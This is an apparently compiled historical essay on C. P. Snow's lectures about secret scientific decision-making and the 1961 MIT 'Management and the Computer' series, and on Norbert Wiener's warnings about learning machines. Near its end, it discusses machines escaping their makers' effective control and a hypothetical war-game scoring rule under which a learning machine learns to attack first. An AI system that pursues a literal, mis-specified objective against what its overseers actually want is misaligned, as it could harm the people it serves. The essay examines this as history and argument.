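# C. P. Snow's 1961 MIT lecture "Scientists and Decision Making" and Norbert Wiener's response

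## Snow's argument about secret scientific decisions, 1960

"Scientists and Decision Making" is a lecture by the British novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow, part of a 1961 series at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on management and the computer. The programme listed it for 5 May, with two discussants, the historian Elting Morison and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Martin Greenberger edited the proceedings, published in 1962 as *Management and the Computer of the Future*. Readers still return to the exchange because it combined Snow's worry about a few people deciding grave matters in secret with Wiener's worry about handing decisions to machines. Snow had developed his argument at Harvard five months earlier.

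Snow (1905–1980) came from a poor home in Leicester, took a doctorate in physics at Cambridge and became a fellow of Christ's College there at 25. During the Second World War he ran the selection of scientists for British war research, and he then spent 14 years on the Civil Service Commission, which recruited government officials. Throughout these years he was also writing *Strangers and Brothers*, a sequence of eleven novels, several of them about men manoeuvring for power in colleges and ministries. Snow (1959) wrote in *The Two Cultures*, "By training I was a scientist: by vocation I was a writer." That lecture, which argued that scientists and literary intellectuals could no longer understand one another, made him famous in Britain and America.

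### A handful of men

The Godkin Lectures are a Harvard series on government and public affairs. Friends of Edward L. Godkin, founder of the magazine *The Nation*, established them in 1903, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Faculty's Questions of Who Did It*. Snow gave three lectures, on consecutive evenings from 29 November 1960, under the title "Science and Government", which was also the title of the resulting book. He told the audience that he would stand by the written text but not by what he said aloud, a caveat that applies to quotations from the recordings.

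Snow (1960) began *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1* with the claim on which the rest of his argument depends, that in any advanced society "the cardinal choices are made by a handful of men in secret". Cardinal choices are those that determine whether people live or die. Snow listed the British and American decisions to build the atomic bomb, the decision to use it, the hydrogen bomb, the missile programmes, and the choices governments were then making about nuclear tests. He added public health because he thought choices were made the same way wherever government dealt with a technical subject.

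Snow's claim contains two complaints. The first is that a few men make the choice in secret, so nobody outside the room can object. The second is that the men with the legal authority to choose do not fully understand the choice, or know where it came from or what will follow from it. If both are true, much of the real power passes to whoever explains the science to them.

Snow said that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all made secret scientific choices in effectively the same way, whatever their constitutions laid down. One could always draw a chart of political responsibility that reconciled the choices with parliamentary government, he argued, but it would not describe what happened. He knew nobody who had the right answers and very few people who had begun to ask the right questions. The best he could offer was a parable, as he called it, about two men and two choices.

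### Tizard, Lindemann and radar

Henry Tizard was a naval officer's son, but a blind spot in one eye kept him out of the Navy. He studied chemistry at Oxford and then went to Berlin, where he met Frederick Lindemann, a rich and gifted physicist, in 1908. They became close, though never intimate. Snow read a passage from Tizard's unfinished autobiography about their boxing matches. Tizard was smaller and quicker, and Lindemann lost his temper so badly that Tizard refused to box him again. Both men showed great physical courage testing aircraft in the First World War. Tizard then helped Lindemann get a chair at Oxford. According to Snow, both men realized at about the same time that they would never be scientists of the first rank, and they looked for other careers.

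Tizard went into the civil service, where officials liked and trusted him, while Lindemann moved into high society and met Winston Churchill, who became his friend for life. Snow knew both men and described them as a novelist would. A later review in The New York Review of Books found his excitement about power extravagantly romantic and used his portrait of Tizard as the example.

At the end of 1934 the Air Ministry set up a minor committee, chaired by Tizard, to see whether science could do anything against bombers. He insisted on two colleagues with military experience, the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett. The only promising idea was radar, the detection of aircraft by radio echoes, but in early 1935 nobody knew whether it would work, and decisive experiments were about a year off. The committee reasoned that Britain had no other defence, so backing radar would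 leave the country no worse protected if it failed, and every month of preparation would count if it succeeded. They therefore backed it outright and began teaching officers to use it before anyone had proved it worked.

Churchill, then out of office, was publicly attacking the government for neglecting the country's defences. Ministers tried to quiet him with a seat on a higher defence committee. He accepted on condition that he could go on criticising and that Lindemann would join Tizard's committee. Lindemann arrived in July 1935. The Harvard Crimson, reporting on the first lecture, wrote that "within half an hour" he had called the priority given to radar "equivalent to treason". He wanted resources for his own devices, including infrared detection and bombs to be dropped on enemy aircraft. Hill and Blackett resigned, the ministry re-formed the committee without Lindemann, and the radar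 stations were working by the Battle of Britain in 1940.

This half of the parable is awkward for Snow's thesis. The decision on radar, which was the good one, was as secret as any on his list, and a handful of men made it. Churchill's open political campaign in Parliament and the press, which Snow had wanted to succeed, brought Lindemann into the deliberations. The episode supports the narrower claim that when a few people decide in private, a great deal depends on who they are.

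### The bombing figures

Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, and Lindemann, soon to be Lord Cherwell, came in with him. Tizard lost his influence, but first he pushed through the plan to give British military science to the Americans more than a year before they entered the war. In the spring of 1942 Lindemann circulated a paper on bombing German towns. According to Snow's summary, quoted in Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation*, the paper's central claim was that Britain could destroy half the houses in every German town of 50,000 people or more if it concentrated all its effort on making and using bombers.

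Tizard studied the statistics and concluded that Lindemann's estimate was five times too high. Blackett, working independently, concluded that it was six times too high. After the war the bombing survey found that it had been ten times too high, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960). If the error applies directly to the number of houses destroyed, Lindemann's figures, which went to the Cabinet, imply 10,000 houses destroyed in a town of 20,000. Tizard's correction reduces that to 2,000, Blackett's to about 1,670, and the survey's to 1,000, or one house in twenty. Tizard's and Blackett's figures were therefore also too high, by factors of two and about 1.7, but they were far closer than Lindemann's.

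The letters of April 1942 show a more complicated quarrel than the lecture does. Tizard (1942), in *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, doubted that the policy could be decisive before the middle of 1943, so he was objecting to its timing as much as to the arithmetic. Two days later Cherwell (1942), in *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*, answered that an intensive campaign would be catastrophic for Germany even if Tizard's low figures were right. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, compared the tonnage of bombs that Cherwell thought necessary with a separate estimate by the air commander Arthur Tedder, found only slight differences, and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. Cherwell provided the policy's numbers and a route to Churchill, but parts of the air force were already thinking along the same lines.

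The forecast was still wrong. Tizard said after the war that Britain had used more manpower and resources on the bombing than Germany had lost in manpower from the damage. The majority's treatment of the people who had pointed out the error troubled Snow as much as the error itself. He told his Harvard audience that the minority view was "not only defeated, but squashed", and that the atmosphere had the faint smell of a witch hunt. People called Tizard a defeatist, and he sat out the rest of the war as president of Magdalen College, Oxford.

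### Closed politics and the two euphorias

In the third lecture Snow drew working rules from the story. He used "closed politics" to mean decisions made by a few people with no appeal to a wider assembly or to the public, and he distinguished three forms of it. In committee politics, a small group in which each member has a voice argues and bargains its way to a decision, as Tizard, Hill and Blackett did over radar. Hierarchical politics runs along a chain of command, in a ministry or a large company, where the person at the top seems to decide but in practice needs the consent of people lower down. Court politics is influence gained through one powerful person's trust. Lindemann's hold on Churchill was Snow's purest example, and the most dangerous, because such an adviser answers only to the patron.

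Snow argued that two states of mind make closed politics worse. The euphoria of gadgets is the belief that one favoured device will solve a strategic problem. Lindemann felt it about his aerial bombs, and Snow thought that anyone who felt it was a bad judge of almost any military choice, especially one that involved guessing what other countries could do. The euphoria of secrecy is the intoxication of knowing what others are not allowed to know. People who keep secrets for years lose their sense of proportion and start to believe that only their own side has made a discovery. They should have known better after radar, since the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan had all been running early experiments in secret at the same time, as Snow had told the audience on the first evening.

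His first rule, which followed from the court politics, was never again to give a single scientist, alone among non-scientists, the kind of power Lindemann had. His second was to put more scientists into government at every level, for their foresight rather than because they were wiser than administrators. Snow thought administrators become masters of the short-term solution, and that Western governments were losing the ability to think about the future at all. He believed scientists gained the foresight that government badly needed by working in a field that visibly moves forward.

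It is harder to say how far Snow wanted to open up the decisions themselves. The radio station KPFA, introducing its broadcast of the third lecture, *The Lesson for today* (Snow, 1961), described a plea for "open politics", with the public no longer at the mercy of secret committees and salesmen of weapons. The rules Snow proposed are more modest, since they change who takes part in the closed meetings but keep them closed.

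### "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science"

On 27 December 1960, less than four weeks after the last of his Godkin Lectures at Harvard, Snow spoke to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in New York. "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science" addressed what scientists owe to everybody else, a subject the Godkin Lectures had mostly left out. Snow said that many scientists avoided responsibility by claiming that they only made the tools and politicians decided how to use them. He rejected this division of labour. He argued that science depends on telling the truth about what one finds, so a moral standard is part of the work, and he thought the habit carried over a little into the rest of life. In his experience, scientists were slightly better morally than other intelligent people.

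Snow argued that scientists had a duty to speak because they knew things that others didn't. He thought their morality rested on questioning, while a soldier's rested on obedience, and that a scientist who went to work for the government as a kind of soldier risked losing the habit of questioning. In a 1954 article for The Spectator, he had already described how atomic scientists divided after Hiroshima, when some returned to pure science but more stayed with the bomb project.

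In the best-known part of the address, Snow argued that plutonium is fairly easy to make and that a dozen or more states could arm themselves with nuclear weapons in about six years. With enough bombs in enough hands, he said, some were certain to go off through accident, folly or madness within ten years at the most. An agreement to restrict nuclear arms was also risky, because the other side might cheat, but he thought a sane person would choose that finite risk over a certain disaster.

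The ten years ended at the close of 1970. By then five states had openly tested nuclear weapons, far short of a dozen more, and no nuclear bomb had exploded by accident or in war. There had been close calls in crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968, when the conventional explosive in American hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium. One could still argue that Snow was right to worry. But he had told an audience of scientists, on the authority of science, that something probable was certain, and his whole case for having more scientists in government rested on their foresight.

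### Objections and the 1962 appendix

Defenders of Lindemann, including his former student R. V. Jones, who had run British scientific intelligence during the war, said that Lindemann had never opposed radar and had thought it important from the start. In an appendix to *Science and Government*, Snow accepted that Lindemann may well have seen radar's value, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, but replied that Lindemann had almost fatally hampered it by giving first priority to gimmicks of his own. Snow thus retreated from the drama of the first lecture but not from its point, because a committee short of money and time can lose a project by setting the wrong priorities as well as by voting against it.

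Other critics accepted the story but doubted the remedy. In *Salesmen in Power* (1961), a review for The Spectator, the historian Geoffrey Barraclough called the book brilliant but pointed out that plenty of people without scientific training had questioned the bombing. He argued that placing scientists throughout government would have made no difference to the Suez adventure of 1956, Britain's failed attempt to retake the canal by force. He thought the real subject was the operator, a person skilled at putting a complicated proposition into a form that will sell, and that operators exist in every field. Davidson's *Physicist Zacharias Examines Role of Government's Scientist Advisers* (March 1961) reported a different objection from Jerrold Zacharias, a physicist on President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee. Zacharias found the lectures incomplete because he held that the scientist in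 government was already a full participant in its decisions.

Robert Hutchins, a former president of the University of Chicago, opened his conference talk by rejecting Snow's suggestion that scientists are slightly better than other people. The talk appears in the National Institutes of Health's *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*. Hutchins joked that professors are somewhat worse than other people, and scientists somewhat worse than other professors, but he also had a serious argument. He said that scientists seldom cheat in their published work because their reputations depend on it, and that "the narrower the field in which a man must tell the truth", the wider the area in which he can safely lie. If so, scientists are honest in the laboratory because colleagues check their work, and there is no reason to expect them to stay honest in a ministry where nobody checks.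 This counts heavily against the moral half of Snow's case, but it gives a reason for his warning about the lone adviser.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, objected to scientists as judges of strategy. In "Scientists, Seers and Strategy", a 1963 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that a physicist's authority does not extend beyond physics. Eminence in another subject does not supply the evidence needed to judge how an opponent will react or what it costs to protect an air base. He was still arguing the point in a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books. There he rejected the idea, which he attributed to Blackett, Snow and the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, that game theory had driven RAND's work. His example was a study of where to base American bombers, by a team that included an aeronautical engineer, a civil engineer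 and logistics specialists. They worked for two years before issuing a summary, then took the results to every main directorate of the Air Staff and every major field command. An Air Staff committee spent months reviewing the draft of the final report.

Wohlstetter was describing his own study, so his praise should be discounted somewhat. The case still matters for Snow's argument because many competent people tested a secret decision before anyone acted on it, which shows that closed politics need not be court politics. But secrecy also limited who could do the testing. The study was top secret and barred to foreigners, and Wohlstetter himself remarked that Blackett could not have known what was in it when he criticised RAND's work.

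Snow's main answer to his critics, in the 1962 appendix, was that they had focused on the wrong issue, because his argument did not depend on Lindemann's bad judgment. Even if the adviser were the wisest scientist in the world, he wrote, "we must never tolerate a scientific overlord again". He said he might change the emphasis and tone if he gave the lectures again, but would use the same illustrations and reach the same conclusions.

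Snow's examples do not quite support that claim, because a story about an isolated adviser who was badly wrong cannot show that an isolated adviser who was usually right would also be dangerous. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin saw this at once. Toulmin (1962), in *Scientist-Overlord*, thought the fuller record had settled the question of Lindemann's judgment in Snow's favour, but he could not accept the wider moral. Lindemann held no constitutional power that a reform could take away. His influence came from Churchill's trust, and no rule can stop a prime minister from trusting a friend. Toulmin thought a scientific general staff, giving collective advice as the military chiefs do, was a strong idea, but a leader can ignore collective advice, and sometimes should. He located the tragic fault in how Churchill weighed Lindemann's advice, and his cure was to educate the people who govern, as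 Snow had urged in *The Two Cultures*. The events of 1942 support Toulmin, since the government went ahead with the bombing even though Tizard and Blackett had both checked the figures and found them far too high.

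## Snow's MIT lecture on scientists, computers and decisions, May 1961

MIT turned 100 in 1961, and its School of Industrial Management marked the centennial with eight public lectures on "Management and the Computer of the Future". A grant from International Business Machines (IBM) helped pay for them. According to the programme, printed in the April issue of Computers and Automation (1961), the School asked the speakers to consider what computers could and could not do in activities related to management.

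Most of the speakers built computers, programmed them or used them in research. Alan Perlis, who ran the computation centre at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, opened the series on 9 March with a talk on computers in education. Jay Forrester, the architect of MIT's early Whirlwind computer, spoke next, on managerial decisions. Herbert Simon, also of Carnegie, spoke on simulating human thought, and the Dartmouth mathematician John Kemeny on the library of the year 2000. Snow's lecture, the only one of the eight with "scientists" in its title, came fifth, on 5 May, after a gap of more than five weeks. The programme billed him as "author and critic". The remaining three lectures were about programs, computer design and "What Computers Can Do Better".

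IBM's interest in the series went beyond sponsorship. Three of its senior people chaired or discussed other lectures, but not Snow's. The company had also given MIT its main computer, an IBM 704, in 1956. According to Mamo (2011), in *Post-Industrial Engineering*, a history of computing and office work, IBM had the machine for ten hours a day, while MIT and a group of New England colleges had seven hours each. IBM wanted graduates who could use computers, and giving MIT a free machine was a good way to get them.

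MIT Press and the New York publisher Wiley jointly published the 340-page proceedings, Greenberger's *Management and the computer of the future*, in 1962. The paperback has the same lectures under a broader title, *Computers and the world of the future*. Some library catalogues list its date as 1962 and others as 1965.

### What the machines were doing

Perlis counted more than 100 computers in American universities in March 1961, up from fewer than 25 in 1955. Industry and government had added computers even faster. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) described automation spreading from repetitive clerical work to routine engineering design and to decisions that were fairly tangible and quantitative. It predicted that, as programmers overcame the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on the economic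 and other consequences.

The April issue of Computers and Automation has several examples from that spring. Connecticut had just become the first state to put all its motor registrations, 1.2 million of them, on a computer. If a witness to a hit-and-run in New Haven remembered only a green sedan of a certain cheap make, the police could have the computer search for every such car in the area within moments. The contractor put the error rate at under half of one per cent, far lower than the clerks' rate, though that could still mean nearly 6,000 registrations with errors.

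The Defense Department was using an IBM 705 to catalogue the federal government's three and a half million supply items, partly to stop the armed forces from buying what they already had. Before ordering a new missile with 30,000 parts, officials could search the whole supply system for each part in minutes. Early runs suggested that up to 30 per cent of the parts for new items were already in stock. The American Can Company used a computer to analyse 90-day feeding tests on rats, which helped it decide which food additives and packaging chemicals should go on to the two-year tests that the law required. The analysis had taken a day by hand and now took half an hour. These accounts came from the firms that sold the systems, so the figures for speed and savings deserve some caution.

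None of these is a cardinal choice in Snow's sense. If the computer picks out the wrong green sedan, a policeman knocks on a door and finds an undamaged car. Military computing was much closer to his subject. In a 1961 book that Mamo quotes, Forrester described how the armed forces had automated a series of decisions over ten years: evaluating threats, telling friend from foe, alerting forces, choosing weapons and assigning targets. He wrote that engineers had to turn the "tactical judgment and experience" of military officers into formal rules and procedures to do this. An audience at MIT would have known about this work, since much of it was done there.

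Most of the public argument about computers, however, concerned jobs. The same April issue of Computers and Automation carried an exchange between Victor Paschkis, an engineering professor at Columbia, and John Diebold, a consultant who had testified to Congress on automation. Paschkis thought firms automated only to save labour, and he worried about what people would do with their free time. Diebold answered that the machines also made better use of capital and that the country should buy more of them. Neither asked who would control the decisions that computers helped make. In May, the month Snow spoke at MIT, the magazine printed his "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science", which presented his case about the duties of scientists to its readership of computer professionals.

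### A handful of people

Later writers remember the MIT lecture chiefly for one passage. As they quote it, Snow said that very small numbers of people, nominally scientists, are taking or will have to take decisions that affect much of our lives, including whether we live at all. The people who have to carry out these decisions do not quite understand the argument behind them, and Snow blamed this on the gulf in communication between scientists and everyone else. He ended by describing a handful of people who would secretly decide matters that deeply affect everyone, with no relation to the will of society and no communication with the rest of it.

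The passage is about scientists in general and does not mention computers or the people who program or own them. Reading it as a forecast about programmers goes beyond the text. That reading may be fair, given the occasion, but it needs a separate argument.

Much of the passage repeats Snow's Godkin Lectures at Harvard, including the idea that a handful of people make life-and-death decisions in secret. The gulf in communication is the theme of *The Two Cultures*. In the Godkin Lectures, the men with the legal authority to choose normally could not "comprehend the arguments in depth", in words quoted by The New Atlantis. In the MIT passage, the scientists make the decision, and the people who carry it out cannot follow the argument.

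The Harvard version fits Snow's evidence better. Lindemann was influential, but he did not order the bombing of German towns, and although scientists proposed and built the atomic bomb, a president decided to use it. Perhaps Snow meant "nominally" to cover this, since by 1942 an adviser like Lindemann was a scientist mainly in name. But if scientists only advise, it matters a great deal whether politicians can judge their advice, and the MIT wording leaves the politicians out.

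The point about execution adds something, because a person who carries out a decision without understanding the reasons for it cannot tell when those reasons have stopped applying. The early radar training in Snow's own story avoided this problem. The people who had to act on the stations' reports were ready when the stations were, because Tizard's committee, despite its secrecy, had kept them informed.

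### Secrecy, small numbers and poor communication

The passage combines three complaints: decisions are secret, few people make them, and scientists and non-scientists cannot talk to each other. These problems can occur separately. A small cabinet may be open about its reasons, and a government can publish a technical report that hardly anybody can read.

Snow has stronger evidence on secrecy than on the other two. Secrecy did not cause the mistake of 1942, which Tizard and Blackett caught, but it kept the dispute among people the government could ignore. No member of Parliament or newspaper could take up their side, because none knew about the dispute.

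The Spectator, reviewing the Harvard lectures in April 1961, also gave two reasons why decisions stay secret. Some must be secret for security, while others are secret in effect because the science is so hard to understand that only a handful of people can choose intelligently. The review added that such decisions commit so much money and manpower that they are in practice irreversible, so the public has little left to decide if it learns of them later. Toulmin went further in summarizing Snow's position, saying that the scientists' arguments were never explained to the voters and never could be.

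Computers mainly affect the kind of secrecy that comes from technical difficulty. Connecticut's registration system was not secret, and its contractor willingly described it in a magazine. But publishing the program would have helped few of the state's drivers, because most could not have read it and worked out how it matched a car to a description. In air defence the rules were both classified and technical, so using a computer there could shut the public out for both reasons.

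The complaint about small numbers is harder to assess, because small groups made both the right decision on radar and the wrong one on bombing. Snow's warning against the lone adviser concerns how the few are organised and does not show that there should be many. Computers, however, allow a small group to decide more cases. A department that decides a million cases by hand needs a large staff, whose members will notice some absurdities and quietly correct others. With a computer, a few people can write a rule that the program applies to every case. The supply centre's computer could handle 100,000 transactions a day, twice as many as the old method. The small group that writes the rule gains power even if none of its members seek it.

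Access to the machines was also limited. Mamo describes how users of MIT's IBM 704 at first reserved time and ran the computer themselves. As demand grew after 1957, when the language Fortran made programs easier to write, the staff took over. Users handed in their programs, trained operators ran them in sequence, and the results came back 24 to 36 hours later. If a program had a mistake, the user had to submit it again and wait just as long. In January 1959 John McCarthy, who was to be a discussant at the series' seventh lecture, proposed time-sharing, in which one computer would serve many users at once and answer each of them quickly. The number of people who could use a computer directly therefore depended partly on how engineers chose to design the system, and could rise as well as fall.

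Poor communication is the complaint that computers seem most likely to make worse. Suppose an officer at a radar screen in 1961 sees that the computer has marked an aircraft as hostile. The engineers who wrote the rules are elsewhere, and the officers whose judgment they drew on may have retired. The officer has minutes to act and doesn't know why the computer marked the aircraft as hostile. This is a nearly pure case of Snow's worry about execution.

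Even the engineers might not be able to help. Fernando Corbató, one of the two men who ran MIT's computation centre from day to day, told the National Science Foundation in 1957 that a machine like the 704 was so complex that "its designers literally are not aware of all of its capabilities". He was asking for money to study the machine, and he meant the remark hopefully, since undiscovered capabilities might make the computer more useful. But it weakens Snow's assumption that a few people understand the argument and many do not, because it was possible that nobody fully understood a large computer.

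There is also a serious argument for programming decisions, because someone has to write down the rule, and others can inspect a written rule in a way they can't inspect an adviser's judgment. Churchill trusted Lindemann, but nobody could check how Lindemann had weighed one thing against another. Perlis told the MIT audience that programmers must provide for every eventuality, however unlikely, and that many students failed to do this even for something as simple as solving a quadratic equation. A government that had to program its bombing policy would have had to state how many houses it assumed each ton of bombs would destroy. But checking the figures had not stopped the bombing in 1942, and a written rule helps only if somebody outside the group that wrote it can read it and has the standing to object.

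Others soon tied the worry about public ignorance directly to computers. *Cybernation* (Michael, 1962), a pamphlet on automation by computer, has a chapter on decisions and public opinion whose headings include "Privileged Information" and "The Inevitability of Ignorance".

### Teaching everyone to program

Before the MIT lecture, *The Two Cultures* had proposed better education as a remedy, and Snow's Godkin Lectures at Harvard had proposed more scientists at every level of government. Both remedies work by improving communication. Discussing the Godkin argument on the BBC's *A Point of View*, the historian Lisa Jardine explained that people in government can work towards agreement, or at least informed disagreement, on a scientific matter only if enough of them know how a scientific argument works.

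Earlier in the series, Perlis had proposed a version of this remedy for computers. He wanted every university student to be introduced to the computer, engineers and scientists in their first year and liberal arts students by their second, because computers mattered to "the problems of our time" generally. He thought students had to write programs and see them run, not just hear the machines described. Carnegie had tried the course on 46 students in the autumn and was giving it to another 200 that spring, with about 20 problems per student each term. The instructors could not mark the resulting 5,000 or so programs, so Perlis's staff programmed the computer to grade them and keep the students' marks.

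If Snow was right about the gulf, this was a practical way to narrow it, and more specific than a general wish for scientific education. A civil servant who had made mistakes in writing a program would at least know that programs could be faulty. But education works slowly, and it cannot supply facts that the government withholds. Jardine gave an example from the last months of the war, which The New Atlantis retells. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt on behalf of the physicist Leo Szilard, who was working on the atomic bomb. All three were educated men, but because Szilard's work was secret, neither he nor Einstein could explain to the President how catastrophic it would be to use the bomb on civilians.

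## How Wiener and Morison answered Snow

Norbert Wiener and Elting Morison, the discussants of Snow's lecture, already had views on its subject, and Wiener had been publishing his since 1947. The statements below show where each man stood on the questions Snow raised, but they come from other occasions between 1947 and 1964 and do not record what either said to Snow that evening.

### Wiener's refusal of 1947

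Wiener (1894–1964) earned his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught at MIT from 1919. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of anti-aircraft fire, which requires predicting where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives. After the war a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime report. Wiener refused, and The Atlantic Monthly printed his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels".

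Wiener argued that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He believed that anyone who passed on information about a weapon made its use almost certain, so a scientist was responsible for choosing whom to tell. He refused to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of militarists. He also feared what computers would do under secret military and industrial control, according to an essay on his life in The New York Review of Books.

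Wiener knew that refusing would not stop the work, and he admitted in the letter that the company could find the old report elsewhere. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) argued that scientists could not suppress the new machines. If the scrupulous ones tried, they would leave the field to the least responsible engineers. The best they could do was to help a large public understand what was coming, and to keep their own research in subjects far from war, such as physiology. Some people hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh cybernetics' contribution to the concentration of power, but Wiener called that "a very slight hope".

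Snow wanted more scientists inside government, but Wiener said that working for government and industry endangered scientists' intellectual health, in remarks reported in TIME's *The Danger of Importance*. He lived by this fairly strictly. His biographer Steve Heims wrote in the introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that Wiener avoided money from government agencies or corporations that might compromise his independence, and that he resigned from the National Academy of Sciences. But he stayed at MIT, which depended heavily on the partnership with government that he criticised. Most of his colleagues thought him an eccentric, though Einstein admired his stand.

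His refusal fits oddly with Snow's complaint, since one expert was deciding alone what other people might know. Wiener at least published his reasons, and he thought official secrecy was mostly futile. He argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could work, and that the United States gave this away by using it. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer, he reasoned, is about halfway to finding it. Snow had reached much the same view from the history of radar.

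### The governing machine

In December 1948 Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* for Le Monde and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would collect information about production, markets and opinion, combine it with a model of average human psychology, and calculate how a situation would most probably develop. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every contest and could, without violence, offer everybody else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation.

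Dubarle saw a serious obstacle, which was that people change the rules as they play and react to each result, so a prediction can quickly go out of date. His example was the Gallup Poll's failure in the 1948 American election. He thought the predictions could be stable under only two conditions. Either most people would have to remain ignorant while a skilled player exploited them, or they would have to be willing to refer their decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges. In both cases Dubarle was describing something like Snow's handful of men, twelve years before the Harvard lectures.

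Wiener quoted the review at length but saw a different danger. He thought the machine was much too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He worried instead that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to tighten their control over everyone else. Political leaders might also govern without the machine, using techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them.

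Wiener thought this had already begun. Government agencies were applying game theory, the mathematics of players who each choose the best strategy against the others, to war and propaganda. He saw signs that the Russians were doing the same, with more attention to how easily their opponents would tire. In his view, a sort of governing machine was already running on both sides of the Cold War, although it consisted of groups of men following a mechanical technique.

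This use of the word "machine" brings Wiener close to Snow. He applied it to bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations whenever people served in them as "cogs and levers and rods". People in such an organisation can answer the question they are given without ever asking whether it is the right one. Lindemann's 1942 bombing paper fits this description fairly well. Much of the quarrel was about whether its figure for destroyed houses was correct. How far destroying houses would bring victory nearer was a separate and harder question.

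Wiener said that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He told of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano because the mechanism interested him, though he had no particular interest in the music. The "euphoria of gadgets" that Snow described is the same fault in a person who advises on weapons.

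### Machines that learn

Wiener discussed the machines themselves in a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 27 December 1959, exactly a year before Snow addressed the same body. The journal Science published the talk the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener began by attacking the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. People drew the comforting conclusion that they could always step in and change what the machine was doing.

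His main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest such program gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as pieces gained or freedom to move. For every legal move, it adds up the weighted features, then plays the move with the highest total. Suppose a piece counts for 6 and each available move for 1. A capture that gains one piece but loses three available moves scores 6 − 3 = 3. A move that captures nothing but gains two available moves scores 2, so the program makes the capture.

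Wiener used "learning machine" to mean a machine that changes how it acts based on its past results. The checkers program stopped from time to time to review its earlier games and look for the weights that best matched the wins. If this review lowers the weight of a piece from 6 to 4, the capture scores only 1 and the program chooses the quiet move. The programmer chose the features and the method of revising the weights, but the program itself set the weight to 4.

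Wiener reported that checkers programs could clearly beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. They were still clumsy in the end game because they used one strategy throughout, and programs that played chess were only fair amateurs. He concluded that the programs had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. His wording allows for some remaining control, since a programmer could still switch the computer off.

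Wiener then argued that even if people can eventually understand anything a machine does, they may not understand it before the machine has finished. A correction helps only if people can notice the trouble, understand it and act before the damage is done. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped it at any time but lacked the information he needed. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs.

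The last step in Wiener's argument was about the purpose people give a machine. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The talisman grants only what the wish literally says. Wiener thought people should expect the same of any machine that acts fast and irrevocably if its makers have not fully conveyed what they want. He argued that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine was the one they really desired, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

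The bottle factory can ruin its owner if it has the wrong purpose and the correction comes too late, even if the factory cannot learn. Learning increases the danger because it hides the intermediate steps, so even a designer who is watching may not see what the machine will end up doing.

### The war game

Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. He thought that automatic devices that did not learn were probably already in use for "push-button" war, and that learning machines might well follow. Snow had also included missiles in his list of cardinal choices.

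A checkers program can learn from thousands of games, but nobody could train a machine on thousands of nuclear wars. Fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. The machine would have to learn from war games, as officers do. Somebody would have to write the rules for deciding who won, and if those rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine could win under them while the country lost everything that mattered, including its own existence.

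As an invented example, suppose a war game awards one point for each enemy base destroyed and subtracts one for each base lost. A country that attacks at the first warning destroys 80 enemy bases and loses 50 of its own, for a score of 30. It also loses 40 of its cities, which the score doesn't include. Waiting scores 0. A machine that learns from this game will learn to attack, which is the correct play under the rules.

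The obvious fix is to subtract points for lost cities. If each lost city subtracts one point, attacking scores 30 − 40 = −10 and the machine learns to wait. If each subtracts half a point, attacking scores 30 − 20 = 10 and again beats waiting, as it does with any penalty below three quarters of a point. Whoever sets the penalty makes a cardinal choice in Snow's sense, possibly years before any crisis, and it may look like a technical detail to everyone who reads the rules.

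The example depends on the machine's policy taking effect without human review. A general who saw the recommendation to attack could reject it. But Wiener's point about time applies fully to missiles. A general with a few minutes to decide may be unable to work out why the machine recommends an attack, and the machine was used because people were too slow.

### Samuel's rebuttal

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in Science in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reprinted on Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, it produces only what someone has put into it. The intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise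 had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

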